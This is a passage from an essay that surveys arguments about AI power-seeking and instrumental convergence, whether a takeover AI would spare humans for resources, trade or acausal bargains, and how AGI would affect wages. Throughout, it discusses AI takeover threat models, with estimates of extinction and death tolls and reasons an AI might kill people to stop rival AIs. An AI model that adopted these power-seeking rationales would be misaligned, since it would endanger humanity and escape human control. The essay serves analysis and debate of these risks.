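| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap the labels "flourish" and "survive unnoticed", the upper lottery becomes the same as the first lower one. Going down also offers a second lottery, so it gives the agent more power by permuted inclusion.

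Let *f*, *s* and *d* be the agent's utilities for the three outcomes, in the order of the table. The expected utility of going up is *f*/2 + *s*/3 + *d*/6, which exceeds that of the first lower lottery by (*f* − *s*)/6 and that of the second by (*f* − *s*)/3. The agent's view of extinction makes no difference, because extinction is equally likely in every lottery. The agent therefore goes up if it prefers humans to flourish and down if it prefers them to survive unnoticed. A symmetric prior makes these preferences equally likely, so the agent is no more likely to go down than up. The extra lower lottery doesn't change this, because it attracts only agents that would have gone down without it.

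Permuted interiority avoids this problem by requiring the stronger position to offer some improvement on the relabelled lotteries in every direction. Some agents that would otherwise have chosen the weaker position then choose the stronger one, which raises the chance of choosing power above a half. Tarsney doesn't calculate how far above, since that depends on the details of the prior.

### Why no ranking covers every choice

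Tarsney proves that no measure can score every position so that an agent with unknown goals is always more likely to choose the higher-scoring of any two.

His proof works with any number of outcomes from three upwards. With four, for example, an agent might choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please might value three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. It can expect 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second, so it chooses the first. An agent that is hard to please might value only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. Its expected values are then 1/3 and 1/2, so it chooses the second position.

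A prior can treat all four outcomes alike and still imply that nearly all agents are easy to please, or that nearly all are hard to please. The observer must therefore know something about how demanding the agent is, even without knowing what it wants. An easy-to-please agent mainly wants protection from a few disasters, while a hard-to-please one would give up that protection for a better chance of getting the one thing it wants.

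Unknown goals are a less serious obstacle to prediction when an agent could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better, whatever the agent wants. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so the prediction that the agent will seek power doesn't depend on perfect control being possible.

Whether the agent would try to get absolute power depends on its chance of success and on how well off it already is. Suppose success would bring its favourite outcome, worth 1, and failure would bring its least favourite, worth 0. The agent should then try if its chance of success is greater than the value of its present prospects, so it needs a chance above 30 per cent if those prospects are worth 0.3, and above 95 per cent if they are worth 0.95. Tarsney expects his results to be much less predictive in a world like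 the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power and seeking more power may mean giving up a quiet private life.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people who fear AI move too quickly between three claims:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
2. Many kinds of intelligent agent would be likely to pursue power.
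3. They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control of its future.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, so he pursues it, but not regardless of the harm to others. He hopes to receive his salary every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Very few people want to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because they find the prospect unappealing.

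The obvious reply is that Thorstad's scruples are final goals, which an agent indifferent to humans would not have. He accepts that such an agent would be dangerous, but asks for evidence that people will build one. An AI can have the wrong goals without being dangerous, for example if it cares slightly too much about green tea. Most of the standard examples of AIs acquiring unintended goals involve very simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys when it should have used them to open chests. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer sooner, and it refused on moral grounds. This is some evidence against the fear that AIs will follow instructions without understanding what people meant. It is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do, because a model can give the right moral answer without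 being motivated by it.

In Tarsney's model, an agent might dislike seeking power for its own sake, or it might enjoy it. Tarsney suggests that an observer who knows nothing about the agent's scruples should consider these equally likely. The possibility of scruples would then prevent certainty about any particular agent, but it would not make agents in general less likely to choose power.

Thorstad also objects to the theorems of Turner and colleagues, who define power as being well placed to achieve one's goals. An agent devoted to saving whales would want power in that sense too. Their way of counting also gives odd results. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that at least as many shuffled rewards favour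 entering it as favour entering either room. So either the danger has a very simple remedy, or the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent would choose. Similarly, splitting extinction into a quick version and a slow one changed its probability.

Thorstad's last objection is to the shuffling. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped the numbers, he would prefer to rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of shuffled versions in which he is a criminal, but it doesn't mean that he only narrowly avoided becoming one. This is a good objection when we know how an agent acquired its values, as we partly do with an AI that people have trained. It matters less for an alien or a god about which we know nothing, because the shuffling then represents our ignorance rather than how the agent acquired its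 values.

### Random desires with more detail

Gallow makes a similar distinction between having something and trying to get it. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take time and might fail. Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire wealth or technology with far fewer drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says there would be few is already assuming something about the agent's desires.

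Gallow also models ignorance differently from Tarsney. His outcomes are detailed enough to include how the agent brought them about. For example, an agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi might not want to interrupt its work to turn humanity into computers, even if it would end up with more digits. He gives each outcome a random value, independent of the others, and proves that for any two actions, the agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second. So an observer who knows only that one plan seizes resources and the other doesn't can predict the agent's choice no better than chance.

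This seems to contradict the two in three chance that the weather god will move, but the two models differ in what they count as the same outcome. In Tarsney's model, an agent can reach the same outcome by different routes, so sunshine can be the same outcome whether or not the god has moved. In Gallow's model, sunshine after moving and sunshine after staying put are different outcomes, and the god might prefer either. The new position then no longer offers every outcome that the old one did, so it does not give more power by inclusion.

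Gallow finds three biases. If he also assumes that the random values follow a normal distribution, actions whose results are more certain are more likely to be the agent's first choice. The agent also tends to prefer actions that leave it more choices later. Suppose a game offers one prize a day for ten days and ends when the agent takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, there is a 90 per cent chance that it will not take the first. The third bias is that the agent often has reason to keep its present desires. Suppose it can either keep its desires and choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that would make it choose a particular one. It could then keep its desires and take either prize, or change them and take the particular one. If these three outcomes are equally likely to be best, it keeps its desires two times in three.

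None of these biases is a general bias towards survival or wealth. Gallow describes an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one in six chance of killing it and gives it the same choice again if it survives. A preference for more choices could lead it to play. The biases also don't clearly favour killing humans, because living among other agents tends to create more decisions, and the results of an attack would depend on a human response that might be hard to predict. Gallow adds that a bias can make an outcome more likely without making it likely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

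The weakest part of Gallow's model is its assumption that the values an agent gives to different worlds are independent. An agent that wants only paperclips values any two worlds with the same number of paperclips equally, however else they differ. Gallow's method, which gives every detailed world its own random value, has no chance of producing such an agent. Yet most of the goals people discuss, from counting sand to making people happy, ignore nearly all the details of the world, and more resources would help with many of them. Gallow could fairly answer that this is an assumption about what minds tend to want, and that his opponents had claimed to need hardly any such assumptions. It would need evidence, perhaps from what we know about evolution or how people train AIs.

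*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the idea of a helpful means also has a gap. Arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to promote a goal, and according to the paper, neither of two existing accounts supports dangerous convergence.

Thorstad and Gallow criticise arguments that powerful agents would be dangerous, but neither proves that such agents would be safe. Tarsney points out that a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent AI seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry.

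### What power-seeking means for the powerless

An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any toppings another suggested. Each of them then has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way, because one can then get what it wants only if the others cannot prevent it. This gives an agent a reason to disarm or remove anyone who could interfere with its plans, but no such reason to remove those who couldn't.

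Even a harmless being may live on top of resources that an agent could use. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016) models an agent in a universe made up of separate regions, some of which it may be indifferent to. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that the agent will interfere with such a region if it can extract more resources than it spends there and the surplus would let it do better elsewhere. This remains true if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gains elsewhere are large enough.

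In the simplest example, every region is a row of 0s and 1s, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a digit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1. If there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns every digit, or all but one, in any region it doesn't care about. In a region it cares about, it turns digits into 1s and burns nearly all the remaining 0s. People who lived in either kind of region and liked its original pattern would lose that pattern. To treat the weak well, an agent must not only care about the place where they live but also want something for it that is compatible with what they want.

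The example leaves out much that would matter in practice. Its agent can take what it likes without resistance, and the 0s and 1s cannot work or offer anything in exchange. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that a powerful agent would trade with humans for as long as trade brought it more than force would. So the same desire for resources could lead an agent to strip the Earth, employ humans or go elsewhere, depending on what humans could provide and how much the agent would lose by sparing them.

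These instrumental reasons also apply only to an agent that still lacks something. A superintelligence that nobody could resist might still want more matter and energy, but a god that could bring about any outcome at will would need neither, and nobody could threaten it. How such a god treated the weak would depend entirely on its final goals, so we could not predict it from instrumental convergence.

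## Weaker agents in the way: the cost of sparing them

The people who have argued most about whether a powerful AI would destroy humans for their resources agree that it would lose very little by sparing them, but disagree about whether it would accept even a tiny loss for their sake.

### Atoms, energy and rivals

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares explains why he expects an AI completely indifferent to humans to destroy them. He starts from Yudkowsky's remark that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Living things also store energy, which an AI could burn to think faster or launch spacecraft sooner. An earlier launch would let it reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range.

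Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on a square metre, but he says he hasn't redone the calculation for years. His figure is somewhat high. Suppose that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, 450 billion of them in land plants, and that burning them releases 40 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. That averages about 43 megajoules per square metre over the globe. Sunlight at the surface averages about 185 watts per square metre, or 16 megajoules a day, so the ratio is a little under three globally and about seven and a half on land alone.

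The whole biosphere therefore holds about as much energy as three days of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. The Sun gives off that much energy in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Burning forests would help an AI that had not yet built much, but would soon make no difference.

Soares answers that an indifferent AI doesn't have to choose between the Sun and the forests. As in his model with Benson-Tilsen, it would take anything worth the effort. It could also kill everyone without touching their bodies, since the Earth would freeze if it surrounded the Sun with energy collectors (a Dyson sphere). The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that rapid industrial growth would more plausibly ruin the climate first.

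Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which could threaten the first even if humans alone could not. He thinks killing everyone would be easier for the first AI than protecting everything it built against a future rival, or watching people closely enough to stop them from making one.

This is a good reason for an AI to stop people from building other AIs, but it could do that without killing them. One commenter suggests that assigning several superintelligent guards to each person would take few resources compared with keeping the person fed. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion using far less than a trillionth of its resources. An AI that had only just gained an advantage over humans might have no guards to spare, and killing most people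 might be its easiest way to win. So the danger from a possible rival is a weaker reason to kill people the more powerful the AI already is.

### Why a small price might go unpaid

People often reply that space is so large that an AI would have no use for the Earth. Yudkowsky accepts that the Earth is a tiny part of what an AI could use, and he has worked out how tiny. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of area πr², where r is the Earth's radius, about 6.4 million metres. By the time sunlight gets here, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is the distance to the Sun, about 150 billion metres. The Earth's share is therefore:

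πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10

An AI with a Dyson sphere could leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth and lose only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares this to $77.18 out of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could afford to send you $77.18, but he won't, because it would serve none of his purposes. Similarly, the AI would have no reason to give up even that little sunlight unless it cared about something on Earth.

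An AI that did care about people wouldn't need a large Solar System to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies use 800 gigawatts, or about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food would take much more, but still only a fraction of that sunlight. Yudkowsky concludes that people's survival depends on whether the AI wants to keep them alive, and very little on the size of the Solar System.

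However, rich people do give money away. One commenter estimated that Arnault had given about $100 million to charity, which is more than a million times $77.18. Yudkowsky's answer is that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen and could not pay for every possible one. At $77.18 each, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts. But the AI would not have to make billions of gifts, because a single gap in the Dyson sphere would let in sunlight for everyone on Earth. Giving each of those people $77.18 would cost Arnault more than $600 billion. Another commenter objected that humans might not be the only ones asking, since earlier AIs could also want an Earth of their own.

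The comparison shows that wealth doesn't make an agent generous to any particular stranger, but not that an AI would have no purpose that included us. Arnault has enough different purposes that some of his money goes to people he will never meet.

### Lasting costs and early delay

The gap in the Dyson sphere would lose energy permanently, but from only one star. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, so an AI that could use them all would give up less than one part in 10^20 of the available energy by leaving sunlight for the Earth.

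An AI would lose far more through delay. If it began on Earth, it would probably build its first factories here, and building them as fast as possible could make the planet uninhabitable. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would slow the AI down by closer to a month than a year. During that time, some galaxies would pass out of reach. A spacecraft leaving today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies now up to about 16 billion light years away, and each year of waiting reduces that limit by about one light year. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so a year's delay would lose roughly two parts in ten billion of the reachable universe. A month's delay would lose a twelfth of that.

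Ryan Greenblatt gives a similar estimate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a 2025 essay for the AI safety research group Redwood Research. He thinks the delay would probably lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. The AI could reduce that loss by keeping people in shelters while it wrecked the rest of the planet. Scanning people's brains and running them as computer programs might use only a trillionth of those resources.

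These figures assume that the AI is patient and has no competitors. If it valued gains 10 per cent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce their value by almost 1 per cent. Greenblatt points out that an AI this impatient would also have less reason to seize power, since much of what it wanted would have lost its value by the time it succeeded. Competition is a more serious objection, because a head start of a few days could decide which of two AIs gets most of the resources, even though it makes almost no difference to the total available. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

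Aliens who already controlled many stars would have much less reason to hurry, because their industry wouldn't depend on Earth. An all-powerful god would have no reason to hurry.

### Whether a little kindness is likely

If an AI had to give up only a billionth of what it could have to spare people, it would need to care about them only slightly. Christiano thinks it might, because people care about many things at least that much. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would willingly spend much more than that on preserving the environment, helping aliens or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy like ours, and sees many ways it could come to care a little about the civilisation that made it. Training would be unlikely to remove such a slight concern, because the concern would hardly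 affect how well the AI did its tasks.

This argument is stronger if an AI has many preferences that arise independently. Suppose it has a thousand, and each has a one in a thousand chance of involving care for existing beings. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. But if all thousand preferences come from a single process that either produces kindness or doesn't, having more of them doesn't make kindness more likely.

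Yudkowsky replies to the same hope in *Transcript*, a question-and-answer session with the podcast *Bankless*. He agrees that a very slight concern would be enough to save us, but he thinks producing it is "basically the same problem as 100% caring". He compares it to making a computer that runs DOS most of the time and Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require someone to write all of Windows 11. On this view, the hard part is getting the AI to care about the right thing, and getting it to care a little is no easier than getting it to care a lot.

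*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives examples of how an AI's slight concern for humans could go wrong. The AI might grant any human's wish, including a wish for humanity's destruction. It might count nearly all animals equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes because they are the most numerous. Its other preferences could also distort its concern for us. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of parasites that cause agony, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would also want to alter us.

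Christiano answers that if you are trying to help some creatures and they hate what you propose, you would normally try something else. He assumes that an AI could have this ordinary, imprecise concern for us and that such concern would be enough to keep us alive. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a superintelligence would find the outcome that best satisfied its exact preferences, and that this outcome would not include people unless those preferences were almost exactly right.

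The comparison with Windows is reasonable if we want a wonderful future, because an AI would need to understand in detail what people value to give us one. It is less convincing if we only want to survive, because leaving people alone with some sunlight is much simpler. In several of the examples from *If Anyone Builds It*, people survive, though in conditions they might hate.

Some of the disagreement is also about what counts as death. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says it is moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he suspects that it might replace us with an improved imitation, which he wouldn't count as letting us live. Greenblatt adds in the same discussion that an AI that cared about people in general might see no reason to favour those already alive.

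In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt tries to put numbers on the dispute. He supposes that misaligned AIs, whose conduct goes badly against their developers' intentions, have seized power. He gives an 85 per cent chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else would reward them for it. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, perhaps because the AIs were impatient or never got round to acting on it. The chance that they have such a motive and it is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70 per cent.

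A reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put the chance of even a slight motive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. With that figure, the result falls from about 70 per cent to about 10 per cent. Neither has a reliable way to measure that chance, so the calculation is more useful for showing where they disagree than for settling the disagreement.

### Hoping for mercy from something stronger

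An AI could also have selfish reasons to spare people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that even an AI that wanted only paperclips could gain by ruling people instead of destroying them. But Dan Hendrycks points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that returning favours makes sense only while humans have something to offer. If they have nothing, the AI's reward for sparing them would have to come from someone else.

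Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, suggests that a superintelligence might treat humans well in the hope that its own, more powerful successor would treat it well. He calls this principle "recurprocity", a blend of "recursive" and "reciprocity". He rates his confidence in it as high, though he says that no empirical evidence supports it.

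The hope makes sense only if the way an AI treats humans affects how its successor treats it. Chakrabarti (2025), in *epistle to the successor*, a letter asking future AIs to spare humanity, suggests how it could. An AI that spread through space couldn't fully control its distant parts, because its signals could travel no faster than light. Those parts might develop different goals and become a threat. If the AI had spared its own makers, it might have helped establish a norm that protected it from the agents it made.

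However, an agent strong enough to destroy its maker would need a reason to follow the norm. It might hope for mercy from something stronger still, but not if it expected never to meet a superior. If everyone knew which agent would be the last, the one before it would expect no mercy and would gain nothing by showing any. The same reasoning would then apply to each earlier agent, back to the first.

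If no agent can be sure that it will never meet a stronger one, even a small chance of earning mercy could make it worthwhile to spare weaker agents. Suppose an AI sees a 1 per cent chance of meeting something that could take everything it has. Giving up a billionth of its resources to spare humans would be worthwhile if doing so raised its chance of mercy in that meeting by more than one in ten million. But sparing humans might just as easily lower that chance, for example if the stronger agent despised waste or wanted the Earth for itself. The AI would have to work out what a far more capable agent wanted, and we face the same problem with the AI.

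Chakrabarti also warns the AI that it might be in a simulation built to test it. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) explains that Bostrom called a similar possibility "anthropic capture". An AI that thinks it may well be in a simulation might do whatever it expects the simulators to reward. Bostrom was describing AIs with modest, easily satisfied goals.

We can see why modest goals matter by comparing the possible reward with the cost. Let p be the probability that the AI is being tested, and let r be the reward for passing, as a fraction of what the AI could gain from the real universe. If sparing people costs a billionth of that gain, it is worthwhile when:

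p × r > (1 − p) × 10^−9

If the simulators can offer a reward worth a millionth of the universe, the AI should spare people as long as p is above about 0.1 per cent. If they can offer only a trillionth, p has to be above about 99.9 per cent. Simulators could fully satisfy an AI that wanted one comfortable computer, but they might have little to offer an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible.

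Even an AI that was sure it was in a simulation wouldn't know what the simulators wanted. Habdank cites the economist Robin Hanson's argument that people who might be living in a simulation should, other things being equal, try to be more entertaining and care less about others. Simulators who wanted to study how AIs destroy their makers might not want to punish an AI that did so.

Habdank's solution is to have the AI believe that it lives in a simulation whose creators use human lives to train minds for work in the world outside. He calls this worldview Simulation Theology. On this view, if humanity died out, the simulation would be worthless and its creators might end it, along with the AI. Habdank offers this as a hypothesis about how to influence AIs and doesn't claim that the worldview is true. He admits that the most misaligned AIs may be the least receptive. A superintelligence could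 also see that he chose the story for its effect and had no evidence that our world was such a simulation.

Chakrabarti also suggests that aliens might be watching and would be more willing to trust an AI that had spared humans. They might, but they would mainly need to know whether the AI kept its agreements with agents as strong as itself, and its treatment of a powerless species might be little evidence of that.

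### Bargains with distant agents

An AI might also record the contents of people's brains before destroying their bodies, then sell the recordings to aliens who wanted to bring those people back. Soares finds this plausible, but he calls such outcomes "exotic afterlives" and still describes the destruction of people's bodies as death.

Some proposed bargains require no contact. In an acausal trade, two agents who can't communicate each predict what the other would do, and each does something the other wants because it expects the same in return. According to one interpretation of quantum physics, the universe keeps splitting into branches. In some branches, humans may have built AIs that share their values. Those humans could make paperclips for an AI in our branch that wants them, if they predicted that it would spare us.

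Suppose humans succeed in one branch out of every thousand and offer a millionth of their resources, divided equally among the AIs in the other branches. Each AI would get about a billionth of a universe's resources, which is roughly the most that Greenblatt expects an AI to give up by sparing people. If humans succeed in only one branch in a million, they would have to offer a thousandth of their resources to give each AI the same amount, and if they never succeed, they would have nothing to offer.

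Christiano thinks arguments for this kind of cooperation are quite strong when the AI would give up so little by cooperating. Soares is unconvinced. He says a related argument, that an agent should cooperate because its choice is evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose, has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely. The AI would have to find such reasoning persuasive before it killed anyone, and the humans in other branches would have to prefer saving us to everything else they could do with the resources.

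### Extinction, mass death and loss of control

People can lose control of their future without dying, and most people can die without humanity becoming extinct. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that evidence for one kind of catastrophe doesn't establish another. In what they call permanent disempowerment, people might live in comfort but never regain real influence over civilisation's direction. An argument for extinction has to explain much more, including why nobody would survive even though people live in many places and can adapt.

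An AI's fear that people will build a rival is mainly a reason to expect people to lose control, because the AI could prevent a rival by taking away their computers and watching them. An AI in a hurry is more likely to cause mass death. If its factories ruined the climate, most people could die even if it kept some alive in shelters, and humanity would go extinct if it wasn't willing to provide shelters. A slight concern for people makes extinction less likely but gives the AI little reason to hand back control.

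Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, estimates that if AIs take control, the chance of human extinction is about 25 per cent. Industrial expansion accounts for about 15 percentage points of this, and most of the rest comes from killing during the takeover and from AIs that actively want people dead. If humanity does not become extinct, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. The expected share of people killed is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half. He calls the essay containing these estimates "pretty low-effort notes", and in an earlier comment he put the chance of extinction at about a third.

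An expected death toll of half of humanity can be an average of very different outcomes. Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill most people or almost nobody. One commenter thinks anything in between is unlikely, because people who learned that the AI's factories were about to boil the oceans would fight back. An AI that had been willing to let some of them live would then have a new reason to kill them all.

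## Weaker agents as labour and trading partners

An agent with no wish to spare people might still keep them alive if they were worth more to it working than dead. It could have a use for our work even if it were better than us at everything. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* gives the example of a master weaver who could wind bobbins faster than any apprentice but leaves the job to the apprentice, because an hour spent winding is an hour away from the loom. The apprentice has a comparative advantage in winding, which means giving up less other work to do it than the master would, even if the master is better at everything. The economist David Ricardo worked out the idea in the early nineteenth century to explain trade between nations.

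### How both sides can gain

Suppose an alien settler and a human neighbour both need tools and cloth. Each can spend the day making tools, cloth, or some of both.

| | Tools in a day | Metres of cloth in a day | Cost of making a metre of cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 20 | 10 | 2 tools |
| Human | 1 | 2 | Half a tool |

The alien is better at both jobs, but it gives up two tools for every metre of cloth it weaves, while the human gives up only half a tool.

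Without trade, the alien might spend 40 per cent of its day on cloth and end up with 12 tools and 4 metres of cloth. The human might spend half the day on each and end up with half a tool and 1 metre. Suppose the human instead makes only cloth and sells one metre to the alien for one tool. The human then has 1 tool and 1 metre. The alien needs to weave only 3 metres, so it has time to make 14 tools and is left with 13 tools and 4 metres after the trade. Both have as much cloth as before and more tools. Any price between half a tool and two tools per metre would leave both better off.

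### Hunger, theft and copying

The human also has to eat. If a day's food costs one tool, selling one metre of cloth pays for it. But suppose the alien wants the local farmland for something else, and the price of food rises to five tools a day. The alien would pay at most two tools a metre, so a full day's weaving earns at most four. The human still has a comparative advantage in cloth and still gains by trading, but can't earn enough to live.

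The example also assumes that either side could refuse the deal and carry on as before. If the alien took a metre of cloth each day, it would have 14 tools instead of 13, so it would gain more by force than by trade as long as taking the cloth reduced its output by less than one tool a day. If it could use the human's land to make more than one extra tool a day, it would gain by evicting the human and giving up the trade.

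The alien buys cloth only because its own time is limited. Suppose it learns to build robots as productive as itself, limited in number only by energy, and each robot uses as much energy as a human needs to live. The human's best day's work, two metres of cloth, is a fifth of what a robot could weave in a day, so the alien would give at most a fifth of the energy the human needs in exchange for it. If the alien improved the robots until they needed only a tenth as much energy, its best offer would fall to a fiftieth of what the human needs.

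The result would be different if something other than energy limited the number of robots. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and is short of computer chips. Any computing time it uses to steer repair robots reduces the time it has to search for primes. People don't need chips to live, so the AI could hire them to look after its machines and pay them in energy or vaccine formulas. If the AI were short of energy instead, it would do better to seize the power supply and let people "starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very powerful AI might end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. It might equally end a chip shortage by building factories, and people would then lose the advantage that made them worth hiring.

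### Human wages under advanced AI

Economists have recently modelled what cheap copies of workers would do to a whole economy. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that the supply of it keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as arts and crafts, which need not. In his model, computers eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. Unlike the weaver and the apprentice, computers and people do not divide this work by specialising, because if only people did some bottleneck task, its output would stay fixed while computers produced more and more of everything else, and growth would stall.

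Nobody in this economy earns more than it would cost to replace them with computing power. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that all computers together might one day perform 10^54. Ten billion brains could contribute at most 10^28, so on these figures workers would earn about one part in 10^26 of all income.

That would be a tiny share of an enormous total, but Restrepo shows that wages as a whole would still be at least as high as before. People could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in an efficient economy their work outside the zone must be worth at least as much. This argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land or other scarce resources. It also assumes that the AIs would leave the zone alone.

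Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks scarce resources will probably win in the end. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace human workers in every task.) He uses a standard formula for an economy's output, Y, and the wage that follows from it:

Y = A·L^a·K^b, so the wage = a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b

L is the amount of labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b add up to less than 1 if the economy also needs something in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, and AI workers multiply the supply of labour by 100. If nothing else changes, the wage falls to 100^−0.4 of its original level, or about 16 per cent. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage falls only to 63 per cent of its original level, and a 58 per cent improvement in technology would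 restore it.

Barnett thinks technology could plausibly improve fast enough to keep wages up for many years. But it can't improve forever, since growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stopped improving, adding AI workers would lower wages. In an economy of humans alone, wages can't stay too low to feed people, because the workforce would shrink. AI workers that needed less energy than a person would remove that limit. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

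Wages could rise for a long time before they fall. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that the effect depends on how easily AI can replace labour. Workers' share of income falls once replacement is fairly easy, but wages fall only if it is easier still. Between those two points, workers earn more even as their share shrinks. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), growing spending on AI shifts part of the economy's income from workers whom AI replaces to those whose work complements it, although total output could grow enough to raise pay for both. The economist Anton Korinek says in his talk *The Economics of Transformative AI* that wages probably benefit until automation reaches some threshold and then suddenly collapse. If he is right, good wages today are little evidence of what wages will be after the threshold.

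Very low wages need not mean poverty. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, argue that people could become much richer while their wages collapsed, because they would also have income from investments. Their company, Mechanize, has a commercial interest in automation, but the point is sound, and retired people already live on such income. The income depends on others continuing to respect people's property. An AI that reliably got its way would need a reason to keep paying dividends to people whose work it no longer needed.

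### Horses and cattle

Something similar has already happened to horses, which worked in return for food and shelter. The United States had about 20 million of them in the 1910s, but tractors and motor vehicles gradually took over nearly all their jobs. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the number of horses had fallen 70 per cent from its peak by 1950 and 85 per cent by 1960, which would leave about three million. Horses must still have had a comparative advantage in some kind of work, but for most of them that work was worth less than their feed.

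Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, takes a more hopeful view of human workers, though he opens with Ricardo's warning that machinery could be "injurious to the labouring class". Many readers responded by asking about horses, whose labour machines had replaced. Tabarrok's *What About The Horses?* (2025) replies that humans are far from perfect substitutes for AI, so they can specialise and trade with it, that they can find new ways to work alongside machines, and that they own the wealth automation will create. Ownership is an important difference, since horses had no property and no say in what happened to them. But property would protect people only while they could defend it, and by definition they could not defend it against a more capable agent that wanted it.

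Some jobs may survive because customers want a human to do them. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* lists entertainment, professional sport and companionship, and compares them to the horses that people still keep largely for fun. Those horses are far fewer than working horses once were, and no economic law guarantees such a job to everyone who wants one. An AI would pay for such work itself only if it shared the customers' preference for humans.

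Engines replaced oxen as well as horses for pulling ploughs and wagons, but cattle numbers grew while horse numbers fell. The United States had about 70 million cattle in 1920 and nearly 100 million in 1960, because farmers kept them for milk and beef, which tractors couldn't produce. Most of the cattle were eventually slaughtered.

People who expect an AI to spare us sometimes point out that we don't kill all the cows. Soares replies that this is because we aren't yet skilled enough to turn a cow's matter into something we would find more useful. Researchers are trying to grow meat in laboratories, and if they succeed, he thinks cow numbers might collapse as horse numbers did. Similarly, he expects a sufficiently capable AI to stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. The remaining horses survive because some people like having them around,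 so he concludes that our survival would depend on the AI caring about us.

His reply is convincing about an AI that could build anything it wanted, but we still don't know how long an AI would take to reach that point. A cow turns grass into milk, repairs itself and makes more cows, and human engineers have struggled to match it. An AI might also find some human abilities hard to reproduce for a while.

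### Hiring ants

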